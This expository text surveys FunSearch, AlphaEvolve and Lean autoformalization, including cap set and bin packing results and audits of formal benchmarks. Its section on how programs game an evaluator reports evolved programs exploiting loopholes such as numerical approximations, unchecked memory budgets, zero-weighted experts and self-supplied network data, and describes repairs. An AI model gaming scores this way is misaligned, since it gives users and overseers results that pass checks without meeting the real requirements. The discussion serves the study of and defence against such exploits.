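To use FunSearch, a person writes an evaluator and a *skeleton*, a program with one function left for the language model to write. In the cap set problem, the candidates are sets of vectors whose entries are 0, 1 or 2. The skeleton lists every vector of a given length and calls a function named `priority` to give each one a number. It then goes through the vectors from the highest number to the lowest and adds each one to the set, unless the set would then contain three vectors that sum to zero. Only `priority` changes during the search, and its first version returns 0 for every vector.

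The prompt contains two earlier versions of `priority`, with the better one last, followed by the header of a third version, whose body the model writes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that two examples worked better than one and that further examples added little. They used Codey, a Google model for writing code, and preferred a fast model to a more capable one because the method needs many samples.

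An evaluator runs the completed program for several vector lengths and combines the scores, for example by averaging them. A typical experiment used 15 processes to request functions from the model and 150 evaluators on ordinary processors to score them.

A search that always builds on its current best program can get stuck on variations of one mediocre idea. FunSearch therefore keeps several separate populations, called *islands*, and takes both examples in a prompt from the same island. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a top program from a surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs whose scores match on every input. It favours groups with high scores and, within a group, shorter programs.

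### Checking a cap set

A *cap set* is a set of vectors in which no three sum to zero modulo 3. Summing modulo 3 means adding each coordinate separately and keeping the remainder after division by 3. Three vectors that do sum to zero form a line. In dimension 2 there are nine vectors, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. The four ways to choose three of them give the sums (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2), none of which is (0,0).

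The skeleton finds this set if it takes the nine vectors in counting order. It accepts (0,0) and (0,1), then skips (0,2) because the three sum to (0,0) modulo 3. Every order gives four vectors in dimension 2, but in higher dimensions the order matters. Counting order always gives the vectors made only of 0s and 1s, so it gives 2⁸ = 256 vectors in dimension 8. Before FunSearch, the largest known set in that dimension had 496.

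There are too many possible sets to try them all. Dimension 8 has 3⁸ = 6,561 vectors, and *X-evolve* (2025), which describes a later system of the same kind, puts the number of ways to choose 512 of them at about 10⁷⁷⁹. Checking one set of 512 takes an ordinary computer a moment. Any two vectors *x* and *y* lie on exactly one line, whose third point is −(*x* + *y*), so the checker computes that point for each of the 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs and looks it up in the set. This avoids testing all of the roughly 22 million triples.

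*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) points out that a finite calculation can settle the claim "this is a cap set of size 512". A reader who distrusts FunSearch's evaluator can write their own in a few lines of code.

### What FunSearch found

FunSearch matched the best known cap sets in dimensions 3 to 7 and found a cap set of 512 vectors in dimension 8. Only 4 of its 140 runs reached 512. At that rate, 20 runs would have had a 44% chance of finding such a set. *New Method for Constructing Complete Cap Sets* (2026) still gives 512 as the best lower bound. Checking the set shows that the maximum is at least 512, but it cannot rule out a larger set. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6.

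The researchers could read the winning function, and they simplified its output by hand into four groups of 128 vectors. The construction resembles the Hill cap, the largest possible set in dimension 6, with 112 vectors.

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap sets grow. If *c*ₙ is the largest size in dimension *n*, the *capacity* is the limit of the *n*th root of *c*ₙ as *n* increases. Any cap set gives a lower bound on the capacity, because joining every vector of one cap set to every vector of another produces a cap set in the combined dimension. The Hill cap gives a bound of 112^(1/6), or about 2.196. The new record set in dimension 8 gives only 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, so it did not improve the bound.

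Better bounds come from *admissible sets*, which describe how to combine small cap sets into much larger ones. Calderbank and Fishburn used this approach in 1994, and Edel used it in 2004. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) made the first improvement in nearly two decades. FunSearch evolved a priority function for building admissible sets, and its first success raised the bound slightly. The researchers read the program and noticed that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. Rotating the coordinates within any group left the resulting set unchanged. They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry, which made the search space much smaller and allowed it to work in higher dimensions.

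| Year | Lower bound on the capacity | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 2.2101 | Calderbank and Fishburn |
| 2004 | 2.2173 | Edel |
| 2022 | 2.2180 | Tyrrell |
| 2023 | 2.2184 | FunSearch |
| 2023 | 2.2202 | FunSearch, with the symmetry |
| 2025 | 2.2203 | *X-evolve* |

The best known upper bound is 2.756, well above the lower bound of 2.2202, so the problem remains open. The evaluator checked only one finite admissible set of 237,984 vectors. The lower bound also depends on a theorem, which people had already proved, that turns that set into a claim about all large dimensions.

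### A score on sampled cases

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also applied FunSearch to *online bin packing*, in which items of various sizes arrive one at a time and each has to go into a bin before the next one appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A common rule, *first fit*, puts each item in the first bin with enough room, while *best fit* uses the fullest bin that can still take the item.

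FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores each available bin. Several of the functions it found use the fullest bin only when the item would almost fill the space left. If an item of size 6 could go into a bin with 7 units left or one with 10, best fit picks the bin with 7 and leaves a gap of 1 that may never be filled. The evolved rules would tend to choose the bin with 10.

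The table gives the number of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum, as a percentage. The OR lists come from a public library of test problems. The Weibull lists are drawn at random from a Weibull distribution, which resembles the distributions in many real scheduling problems. FunSearch evolved a separate rule for the Weibull lists.

| Test lists | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
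| OR1, shortest lists | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4, longest lists | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

For each list, the evaluator can check exactly that no bin overflows and count the bins. But people want a rule that works on lists they have not seen yet, and a score on sampled lists certifies the rule's performance only on those lists. A good average over many random lists is reasonable statistical evidence about further lists from the same source, and the OR rule also did well on lists longer than those used to evolve it. But a good average is little evidence of how a rule will do on lists of a different kind.

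*Beyond the Hype* (2025) objected that nobody had tested such rules on other classes of problem, and that comparing them only with first fit and best fit was too narrow. It set out to test rules written by language models against five hand-designed rules on 12 datasets. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) cites a large benchmarking study which found that many of these rules overfit and generalise poorly beyond narrow groups of cases. This problem does not arise for a cap set, because a program can verify it completely by checking its 130,816 pairs.

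### What AlphaEvolve changed

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. The user still writes the evaluator, but the system can evolve a whole file of several hundred lines in any programming language, whereas FunSearch was limited to a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. The model receives a longer prompt, which can include a problem description, relevant papers and earlier programs with their scores. It usually replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement.

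FunSearch needed evaluations that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, but AlphaEvolve can spend hours evaluating each program and use many machines. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples rather than millions. It also improves as its language model improves, while FunSearch did not benefit from larger models.

AlphaEvolve can optimise several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues found that this often helps even when the user cares about only one score, perhaps because programs that excel on different scores give the model more varied examples. A language model can also grade programs, for instance on simplicity, and the system can use that grade as another score or to discard programs. The language model may grade wrongly, but it cannot make an invalid construction count as valid as long as a conventional check also has to pass.

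For most mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a construction. Each program receives the best construction found so far and a fixed amount of time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. Its score is the quality of the best construction it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. Researchers gain less insight this way. They could read FunSearch's cap set function and learn from it, but a chain of specialised search programs may leave them with only a long list of numbers, which an evaluator can check just as easily.

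The best-known result is a method AlphaEvolve found for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers, using 48 multiplications. It works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve's method consists of 48 triples of lists, with 16 numbers in each list. Together the triples must reproduce a particular table of 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 zeros and ones, and a program can check every entry. The search used decimal approximations, so the evaluator rounded each number to the nearest whole or half number before testing, which meant that any method that passed was exact.

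Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Google also used the system for engineering tasks, such as scheduling work in its data centres. Others soon built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that one such version matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

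### Sixty-seven problems

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and two colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. The researchers also report the failures, including problems they tried only briefly, which gives a fairer picture than a list of successes would.

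Some gains were small. In dimension 11, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Other gains were larger. For one constant in analysis, known to lie between 0.889 and 1, a quick experiment raised the lower bound to 0.896. After two other researchers independently reached 0.902, the team ran AlphaEvolve for several more hours and got 0.961.

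Human advice greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results on some problems. On one about sets of whole numbers and their differences, AlphaEvolve could not beat the record until the team showed it code for a known construction. On another, the team told it only that a construction of a certain size was possible. AlphaEvolve had previously found much weaker ones, but it improved immediately after this hint and eventually reached that size. An evaluator can compare a candidate with earlier ones, but it could not have shown that a much better one existed.

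Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at constructions within reach of current mathematics that nobody had found the time to work out. They do not think it is the right tool for problems that need deep new ideas. It also struggles when the score does not improve gradually as candidates get better.

### From some primes to all primes

In what they call *generalizer mode*, Georgiev and colleagues asked for one program that works for every size of a problem. As with bin packing, the evaluator can test only some sizes, but in mathematics a proof can cover the rest.

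One example concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. The team looked for the smallest possible sets in grids where each coordinate runs from 0 to *p* − 1 and arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*. The evaluator scored each program on many large primes. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the grid.

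The scores supported this formula only for the primes that the evaluator had tested. The team therefore gave the program to Deep Think, a version of Gemini built for long reasoning, which derived a formula for the size of the set and a proof. They gained some confidence by comparing the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. To be certain, they had AlphaProof translate a proof into Lean for one three-dimensional case. Lean's kernel checked that proof, so the claim in that case no longer depended on the sample of primes.

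This worked only for fairly elementary proofs that rely on facts already in Mathlib. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the researchers checked the proofs in four and five dimensions by hand.

### How programs game an evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the evaluator. One common weakness is numerical approximation. For example, an evaluator might check that a function is never negative between 0 and 1 by testing it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (*x* − 0.1)(*x* − 0.2) passes every test but is negative at 0.15. If negative values improve the score, the search will tend to find functions that are negative only between the test points.

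The first problem the team tried went wrong in a similar way. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the relevant integrals numerically. It always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and earned an impossibly high score. If they tried again, they would allow only bounded step functions with fixed step sizes, which worked on related problems.

Other exploits rely on conditions that the evaluator does not check. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for rules that decide which intermediate results a language model should keep in limited memory. The evaluator never checked that the number of results kept matched the memory budget, and an evolved program exploited this. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports a task in which a program had to spread the parts of a language model, called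 experts, evenly across machines. The winning program achieved a good balance by giving 97% of the experts zero weight.

An evaluator may also rely on information that the program supplies. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) examined a task of finding a cheap way to send data across a network. The scorer took the network's details from the submitted plan and never compared them with the real network, so some plans were scored at a fraction of their true cost. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, mention AlphaEvolve programs that get undeserved high scores by returning an unexpected type of data.

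The formula for nearly sound checkers in the opening section assumes that wrong candidates pass at a fixed rate. Evolutionary search makes the problem worse than under that assumption, because it copies high-scoring candidates, including wrong ones, into later prompts. In the worst run of a scheduling task in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score as those programs. Three of the five scorers in that comparison accepted programs that skipped most of the task.

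### Repairs

The best repair is to guide the search with an approximate score and accept results only after an exact check. Examples are AlphaEvolve's rounding of the matrix entries and the record for touching spheres. For the spheres, the evaluator added up a penalty for each overlapping pair, using ordinary computer arithmetic with its small rounding errors. A total of zero would mean a perfect arrangement. The team accepted totals below about 10⁻²⁰, because simple mathematical results then prove that an exact arrangement exists.

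Rerunning a faulty evaluator does not reveal its faults. In the network task, the evaluator gave the same false cost again, and only a comparison with the real network exposed the problem. In the memory task, the researchers added a test of the output's length, corrected the evolved programs and ran them again. The test covered only the exploit they had noticed, and a later stage of the search produced another, so they reported an earlier program as their result.

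Developers can also limit what a program can change. AlphaEvolve cannot edit its evaluation function. *Let the Barbarians In* found that models gamed the score more often, and in subtler ways, when they could rewrite a whole file than when they could only make small edits. *Progress over Points* (2025) describes a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The proposer may alter any of the code, but at run time the evaluator substitutes its own data and measure of error. The best evolved program took 172.68 seconds, and the previous record was 175.2 seconds.

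Another option is to have a second model read the code. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a separate agent inspects every program that passes evaluation and removes suspected exploits before they can influence later prompts. This agent is a fallible grader, but it can only reject programs, so its mistakes either discard good programs or let through exploits that would have passed without it.

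Bäuerle and colleagues gave 11 mathematicians an interface to AlphaEvolve for three months, and the mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments. A critique agent scanned each set-up for known loopholes, and users could test their evaluators before starting a costly run. The study found that people rarely know their full objective at the start and work it out by experimenting. Some loopholes therefore exist because the user had not yet thought of a requirement, and exact arithmetic would not close them.

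These repairs work best when the search produces a finite mathematical object, which can be checked exactly. An evolved scheduling rule has no exact final test, so most of the evidence for accepting it is the same score that guided the search.

### Was the language model doing much?

A few weeks after FunSearch appeared, the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a sceptical review, *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024). He argues that the language model shows very little mathematical understanding. It is given two functions and writes a third, and all the guidance comes from a surrounding algorithm that the model has no information about. Davis writes that even a superhuman mathematician in the model's place would have no opportunity to use its abilities.

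Davis slightly overstates how little the model is told, since the prompt follows the structure of a skeleton that opens with the comment "Finds large cap sets." But Romera-Paredes and colleagues also believe that the model makes little use of the context, and they describe it as a source of varied programs and occasional interesting ideas. AlphaEvolve's design also supports Davis's criticism. Its developers list the lack of benefit from larger models as a limitation of FunSearch, and they now give the model much more information about the problem. Davis also found the simple greedy skeleton a surprising choice and thought better search strategies were worth trying, and AlphaEvolve now evolves the search strategies.

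In an experiment that Davis discusses, the FunSearch team replaced the language model with hand-written random changes to the priority function and left everything else in place. On an admissible set problem, this version needed more than a million attempts to come within 800 points of the best possible score. The best run with the language model started 1,161 points short, was 468 short after 840 calls and reached the optimum after about 1.7 million. The version without the model eventually produced a result that impressed the researchers, so the model mainly made the search much faster.

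More recent evidence instead raises doubt about how much the evolution contributes. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* gave evolutionary search and independent sampling the same budget of model output. After the exploits were removed, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons and by 23% to 28% in the other three. Those three all involved the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible, where editing a good program kept improving the result. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title. Current models apparently do much of the work of finding a good program within a single sample, at least on tasks like these.

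Davis was also right that the publicity went too far. One headline claimed that the system had cracked a famous unsolved problem, but the gap between the bounds of 2.2203 and 2.756 remains. He was right, too, to doubt that FunSearch works because it favours short programs. A program of about 40 lines could in principle find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility, but it would take far too long to run.

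His forecast has held up less well. He called FunSearch one of the "most niche and least promising" ways to apply AI to mathematics, and warned that the field's history is full of one-off successes. FunSearch's successor has since produced new results on many unrelated problems, and mathematicians in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues have published several papers on what they found with it. The method still needs a program to score candidates, though, and general-purpose models have made progress without one. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits OpenAI's models with resolving many of Erdős's problems. Its benchmark, however, consists of open problems whose submitted answers a conventional program can check without a formal proof.

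## Does the formal statement say what was asked?

FunSearch can start only after a person has turned the question into an evaluator, and a generated program can score well while violating any requirement that person forgot to include. Similarly, a person or a program must write the question as a formal statement before a theorem prover can start, and the prover works only on that statement.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches the original question, because the question is not among its inputs. Adding the question in English wouldn't help, since the kernel processes only formal text. Adding a second formal version for comparison would raise the same doubt about that version.

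### Three misstatements

Functions in Lean return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib picks a convenient value where ordinary mathematics leaves an expression undefined. Dividing by zero gives zero. This causes no contradiction, because theorems that need a nonzero divisor include that as a hypothesis, but it can change the meaning of a question. Take the claim that for every real number *n* there is an *x* with *n*/*x* = 0. In ordinary mathematics this is false for any nonzero *n*. Lean accepts a one-line proof:

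```
theorem zero_quotient (n : ℝ) : ∃ x : ℝ, n / x = 0 := ⟨0, div_zero n⟩
```

The proof sets *x* = 0 and uses Mathlib's lemma that *n*/0 = 0. Adding the condition *x* ≠ 0 restores the intended meaning, and the claim can then be refuted in Lean for, say, *n* = 5.

A *vacuous* theorem has hypotheses that nothing satisfies, so any conclusion follows from them. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) give an example in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of the problem sets used to test Lean provers. An Olympiad problem concerns an infinite repeating word in the letters a and b, with smallest period *N*. An early Lean version in the CombiBench collection expressed "smallest" by saying that no number below *N* is a period. But zero is below *N*, and in Lean zero counts as a period of every word, because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. The hypotheses therefore contradict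 each other, and a few lines can prove the theorem without solving the actual problem. Considering only periods greater than zero fixes the error.

Subtraction in the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. A problem in the FormalMath collection asks how two sets are related. *M* contains the values of *a*² + 1, and *N* contains the values of *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. The Lean version works in the natural numbers, which changes the first few values of the second formula:

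| *b* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b*² − 4*b* + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| The same formula in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

*M* is {2, 5, 10, 17, …}. In ordinary arithmetic *N* also contains 1, so *M* is a proper subset of *N*, which matches the answer key. In Lean *N* contains neither 1 nor 2, so *N* is a proper subset of *M* instead, and the formal statement of the correct answer is false.

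This last error is the least dangerous of the three because a prover can expose it by finding a disproof, while the other two lead to an accepted proof.

### How a model translates mathematics

*Autoformalization* is the automatic translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language. For AlphaProof, Hubert and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on examples that each contained a problem in ordinary language, an explanation of how to formalize it, and the resulting Lean statement. Experts formalized about 2,500 problems by hand but wrote detailed explanations for only about 50. The team used those 50 to prompt Gemini for more explanations, which brought the collection to about 7,000 examples.

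The next step used problems for which the team already had an expert's Lean version. The translator produced its own version, and AlphaProof, using little computation, tried to prove the two equivalent. Each success became a new training example, and the collection grew to about 70,000.

The test needs its limit on computation because any two true statements are logically equivalent. Someone who can prove both Fermat's Last Theorem and 2 + 2 = 4 can also prove that each implies the other. With a strong enough prover, the test would accept any true statement as a translation of any true theorem. It is informative only when the prover is too weak to prove both statements outright and has to derive each from the other. For easy problems, the test might accept a bad translation even with a weak prover.

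Before the 2024 Olympiad, the team tested the translator on 50 Olympiad problems and 50 Putnam problems. A panel of about three Lean experts judged one Lean statement per problem, accepting 60% of the Olympiad translations and 64% of the Putnam ones. Among the Olympiad problems, the rate was 81.3% in algebra and 76.9% in number theory, but only 33.3% in combinatorics. Combinatorics problems often describe games or arrangements that Mathlib has no definition for, which may explain the gap. With only 50 problems in each set, the overall rates could easily be off by ten percentage points.

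Newer models probably translate better than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, but MechGeo still found 14 faulty geometry translations. Because it used counterexamples, it could only have found translations that were false.

### Harmless in training, fatal in an answer

AlphaProof's inaccurate translations were still useful in training, because the network learns from any proof or disproof that Lean accepts, even when the formal statement differs from the original problem. For example, it still learns something about refutation by disproving the mangled claim about *M* and *N*. Hubert and colleagues also produced many translations of each source problem, which made it more likely that at least one was right.

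A proof of a wrongly translated problem doesn't answer the original question, and the share of such proofs among those Lean accepts can be higher than the translation error rate. Suppose a model translates 100 hard problems and gets 60 right, and the prover proves 20 of those. Suppose also that the errors made 20 of the 40 wrong translations easy enough for the prover to prove, and that it proves none of the other 20. Lean has then accepted 40 proofs, and half of them answer a different question, although only 40% of the translations were wrong.

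Translating each problem several ways and keeping the first version proved would make mistranslations more common, because the prover tends to prove the accidentally easy versions first. FunSearch's evolution selects for flaws in an evaluator in much the same way.

At the 2024 Olympiad, experts formalized the problems by hand, and the team ran the automatic translator as a side experiment. The translator correctly formalized P1, P2 and P6, the same three problems that AlphaProof solved. A fully automatic run might have solved them too, but an expert would still have had to check the translations.

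### Ways to judge a translation

Compilation is the easiest test to run, but a weak one. Lean rejects a statement that refers to an unknown lemma or adds a number to a set, but all three misstatements above compile. By default, Lean also treats some undeclared names as new variables, so if a model mistypes a variable's name, Lean may silently add a second variable, and the statement then concerns an unrelated quantity. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching this feature off.

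AlphaProof's translator took a majority vote among its outputs, using their agreement as a rough estimate of its own reliability. This is one of the few places where these pipelines rely on a model's assessment of its own reliability. The vote fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

Hubert and colleagues also list a test they call cycle consistency, which usually means translating the Lean statement back into ordinary language and comparing it with the original. Back-translation can catch a missing condition or a dropped part of the question. It is less good at catching errors that depend on Lean's conventions, because a translator may render the formula as a mathematician would read it. For example, the faulty hypothesis in the CombiBench problem translates back as "no number smaller than *N* is a period", which sounds right.

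A prover is better at finding such errors. It can try to prove the negation, which exposes false statements, or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, which exposes vacuous ones. But neither test can show that a true statement is too weak. An exercise from an algebra textbook asks for a proof that, for some prime *p* that divides 312, every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow *p*-subgroup, meaning a normal subgroup whose size is the largest power of *p* that divides 312. One Lean version left out the condition that *p* is prime. Taking *p* = 1 then gives the subgroup with a single element, which is always normal. The negation is false and the hypotheses are consistent, so neither test detects the error.

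To detect that error, a person who knows Lean or a language model acting as a grader must compare the formal text with the English.

### What audits of the benchmarks found

Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five collections of Lean problems. Several exist in competing versions, so the audit covered 13 variants with 10,318 problems in total, many counted more than once.

The main tool is a set of 12 programs that look for suspicious patterns. For example, when a statement divides by *b*, one program tries to prove from the hypotheses that *b* is not zero, and issues a warning if it fails. Other programs search small values for a counterexample, try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, or look for added axioms. The programs issued 4,833 warnings and proved 398 of them to be real defects.

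| Collection | Problems | Warnings | Proven defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full set | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| FormalMath, short set | 425 | 213 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| miniF2F, seven variants | 244 to 488 each | 37 to 193 each | 0 to 13 each |

Half of the proven defects are axioms declared in the ProverBench files, which a solver could cite instead of proving anything. The other 199 are about 2% of the problems counted. The warnings are harder to interpret because a statement can trigger several, and many are false alarms. For instance, the program may not recognise that a variable is always positive. The researchers labelled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and found that 42 pointed to real issues.

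These programs look for technical hazards, so they miss a well-formed statement that means something different from the original problem. The true rate of unfaithful statements is therefore higher than 2%, but the audit does not estimate it. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, offers one estimate. They audited proofs released by the developers of several leading provers, using an axiom check, a search for banned tactics, an attempt to refute each statement, and an automatic comparison of its meaning with the original problem. The comparison flagged 15.2% of the problems in DeepSeek's version of the miniF2F test set as misaligned.

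That figure is within 1.2 percentage points of the rate that human experts found in an earlier project called ReForm. This is only mild support, because two methods can flag equal shares of a collection while disagreeing about which problems are faulty. ProofGate's comparison also relies on a general-purpose model of sentence similarity, which seems poorly suited to noticing a missing condition such as "greater than zero".

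The proofs did much better than the statements. Yang and colleagues found no `sorry` and no unexpected axioms in 635 proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, although 11 of the Kimina proofs relied on compiled computation. The miniF2F proofs released by Goedel-Prover-V2's developers are only the problem statements with `sorry` in place of each proof, so nobody can audit the model's miniF2F score from the public files.

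### What defects do to the scores

Defects can raise or lower a prover's score, as the errors in miniF2F did. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with proven defects, corrected the statements by hand, and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were impossible. Of the corrected versions, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter prover solved three and Kimina's 8-billion-parameter prover solved two.

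Weakened formal statements raise a prover's score. One miniF2F problem requires a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and the conditions for equality, but several Lean versions omit the conditions. Another problem requires the value of a function at a particular point, but the Lean version requires only a rule for calculating it. Provers' success rates fell when the corrected statements in ProofNet# replaced ProofNet's weakened ones.

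The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is weak evidence of the problems' quality. They matter most when scores are near 100%. AlphaProof's best result on the miniF2F test was 99.6%, which is all but one of the 244 problems. At that level, a single faulty statement can change the ranking of two systems.

Even carefully written collections go out of date because Lean and Mathlib change quickly, and a statement may stop compiling or need a new definition. When ProofNet appeared, Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set (a closed set with no isolated points), so ProofNet's statement spelled out the condition. ProofNet# uses the definition Mathlib later added. A mathematician would treat the two versions as interchangeable, but a Lean proof has to establish that they are equivalent. Some errors also come from the source problems. One source problem in ProverBench swaps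 two variables in its answer, and a perfect translation would preserve the mistake.

### Open problems solved by mistake

Someone usually knows the right answer to a benchmark problem, so a strange result may arouse suspicion. Open problems lack that protection. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount three cases from the catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős, drawing on a 2025 account by Boris Alexeev, who had built a pipeline that used ChatGPT to explain published proofs and Harmonic's Aristotle to formalize them.

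Aristotle found a proof for Erdős problem 124 without human help, but the formulation it proved was weaker than the one Erdős intended. Nobody noticed the difference until the proof turned out to be trivial. In problem 56 the formal version lacked a hypothesis, and in problem 480 it required *m* to be nonzero when the condition belonged on *n*.

The problem 124 case also suggests that when a prover settles in a few lines a question that has resisted mathematicians for decades, an error in the statement is more likely than a neglected easy proof. Proof length won't reveal the error if the weakened problem is still hard. OpenAI's model needed 1.2 million lines to formalize the unit-distance counterexample, and nobody could have judged from the length of such a proof whether the theorem matched the question.

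On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical framework behind particle physics. The company described this as part of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, argues that the Lean code proves only "weak existence". Roughly, a weak existence proof shows that some limiting object exists, but not that it has the properties the theory needs. The official problem description excludes such a result unless the proof also establishes those properties by other means.

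A hostile critic wrote the post, and the physicists whom OpenAI asked to examine the proof published their own assessment with the code. But the disagreement is about what "existence" should mean in the statement, so checking the proof with another kernel would not settle it.

A formal statement can also be faithful while the accompanying paper describes a different proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports on a study of OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The existence of the Lean proof was therefore not a good reason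 to trust the paper's individual steps, because the kernel had checked a different argument.

### What people still have to read

Checking that a formal statement says what was asked takes far less reading than checking its proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript with ten new results in mathematics and computer science, along with Lean proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a post on a technology company's blog, one file in the release lists twelve main theorems, with the name, location and axioms of each. A reader checking what Lean has verified can therefore start from those twelve statements.

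Quartz (2026) reported that the release contained no `sorry` and took this to mean that every step was fully verified. That reasonably describes the proofs, but the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, rightly cautioned that the theorems might still not say what OpenAI claimed. The model had written the Lean versions itself. According to noze, the same file lists the review status as "agent-reviewed", so human review was apparently still to come.

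Checking twelve statements can also be more work than it sounds. One of the ten results is about a non-sofic group, and a Lean theorem about such a group is only as good as the definition of "sofic" it uses. If Mathlib already has the definition, as it did for Kevin Buzzard's group schemes, many people have used it and proved things about it. Otherwise the reader has to trace each new definition back to familiar ones. The reader also has to look for hypotheses that assume a hard theorem, like the one in the first formalization of the unit-distance result. Comparator helps only after someone has approved the statement.

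Authors can make this reading easier by testing hypotheses and definitions as programmers test code. They can construct an object that satisfies all the hypotheses. With the CombiBench problem, they would have found no word that does. For a new definition, they can prove that it includes the standard examples and excludes the standard non-examples. Lean checks these proofs, so the reader only has to decide whether the examples are the right ones.

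A formal statement can be short even when its proof is very long. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude and announced on 20 November 2026. The proof takes about 17 million lines of Lean, and the organisation that develops Lean said the next day that it had full confidence in the proof. Mathlib's formal version of the hypothesis takes only a couple of lines. In that version, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, then *s* has real part 1/2, unless *s* is a known trivial zero or *s* = 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean has to give it one, so the definition explicitly excludes that point. If the proof ends in this statement, a specialist can check in an afternoon whether the statement matches the hypothesis, including the definition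 of the zeta function.

People make mistakes here too, and the audit itself probably contains one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a Lean version of a linear algebra exercise as defective because it omits the condition that the space *V* is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. The exercise is to show that *V* has a subspace that meets the null space of a linear map only at zero and that the map sends onto its whole range. This also holds in infinite dimensions, because the axiom of choice, which is available in Lean, guarantees such a subspace. The Lean version appears to be a true and more general theorem, and any proof of it would also settle the textbook exercise.

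### Whether model graders bring back the unreliable judge

There are far too many formal statements for experts to read them all, so developers increasingly ask language models to judge whether the statements match the original problems. This makes the pipeline rely on a fallible judge, which the kernel was meant to avoid, and puts that judge at the start, where no later step can correct its mistakes. If the grader resembles the model that wrote the translation, both may misread a problem in the same way.

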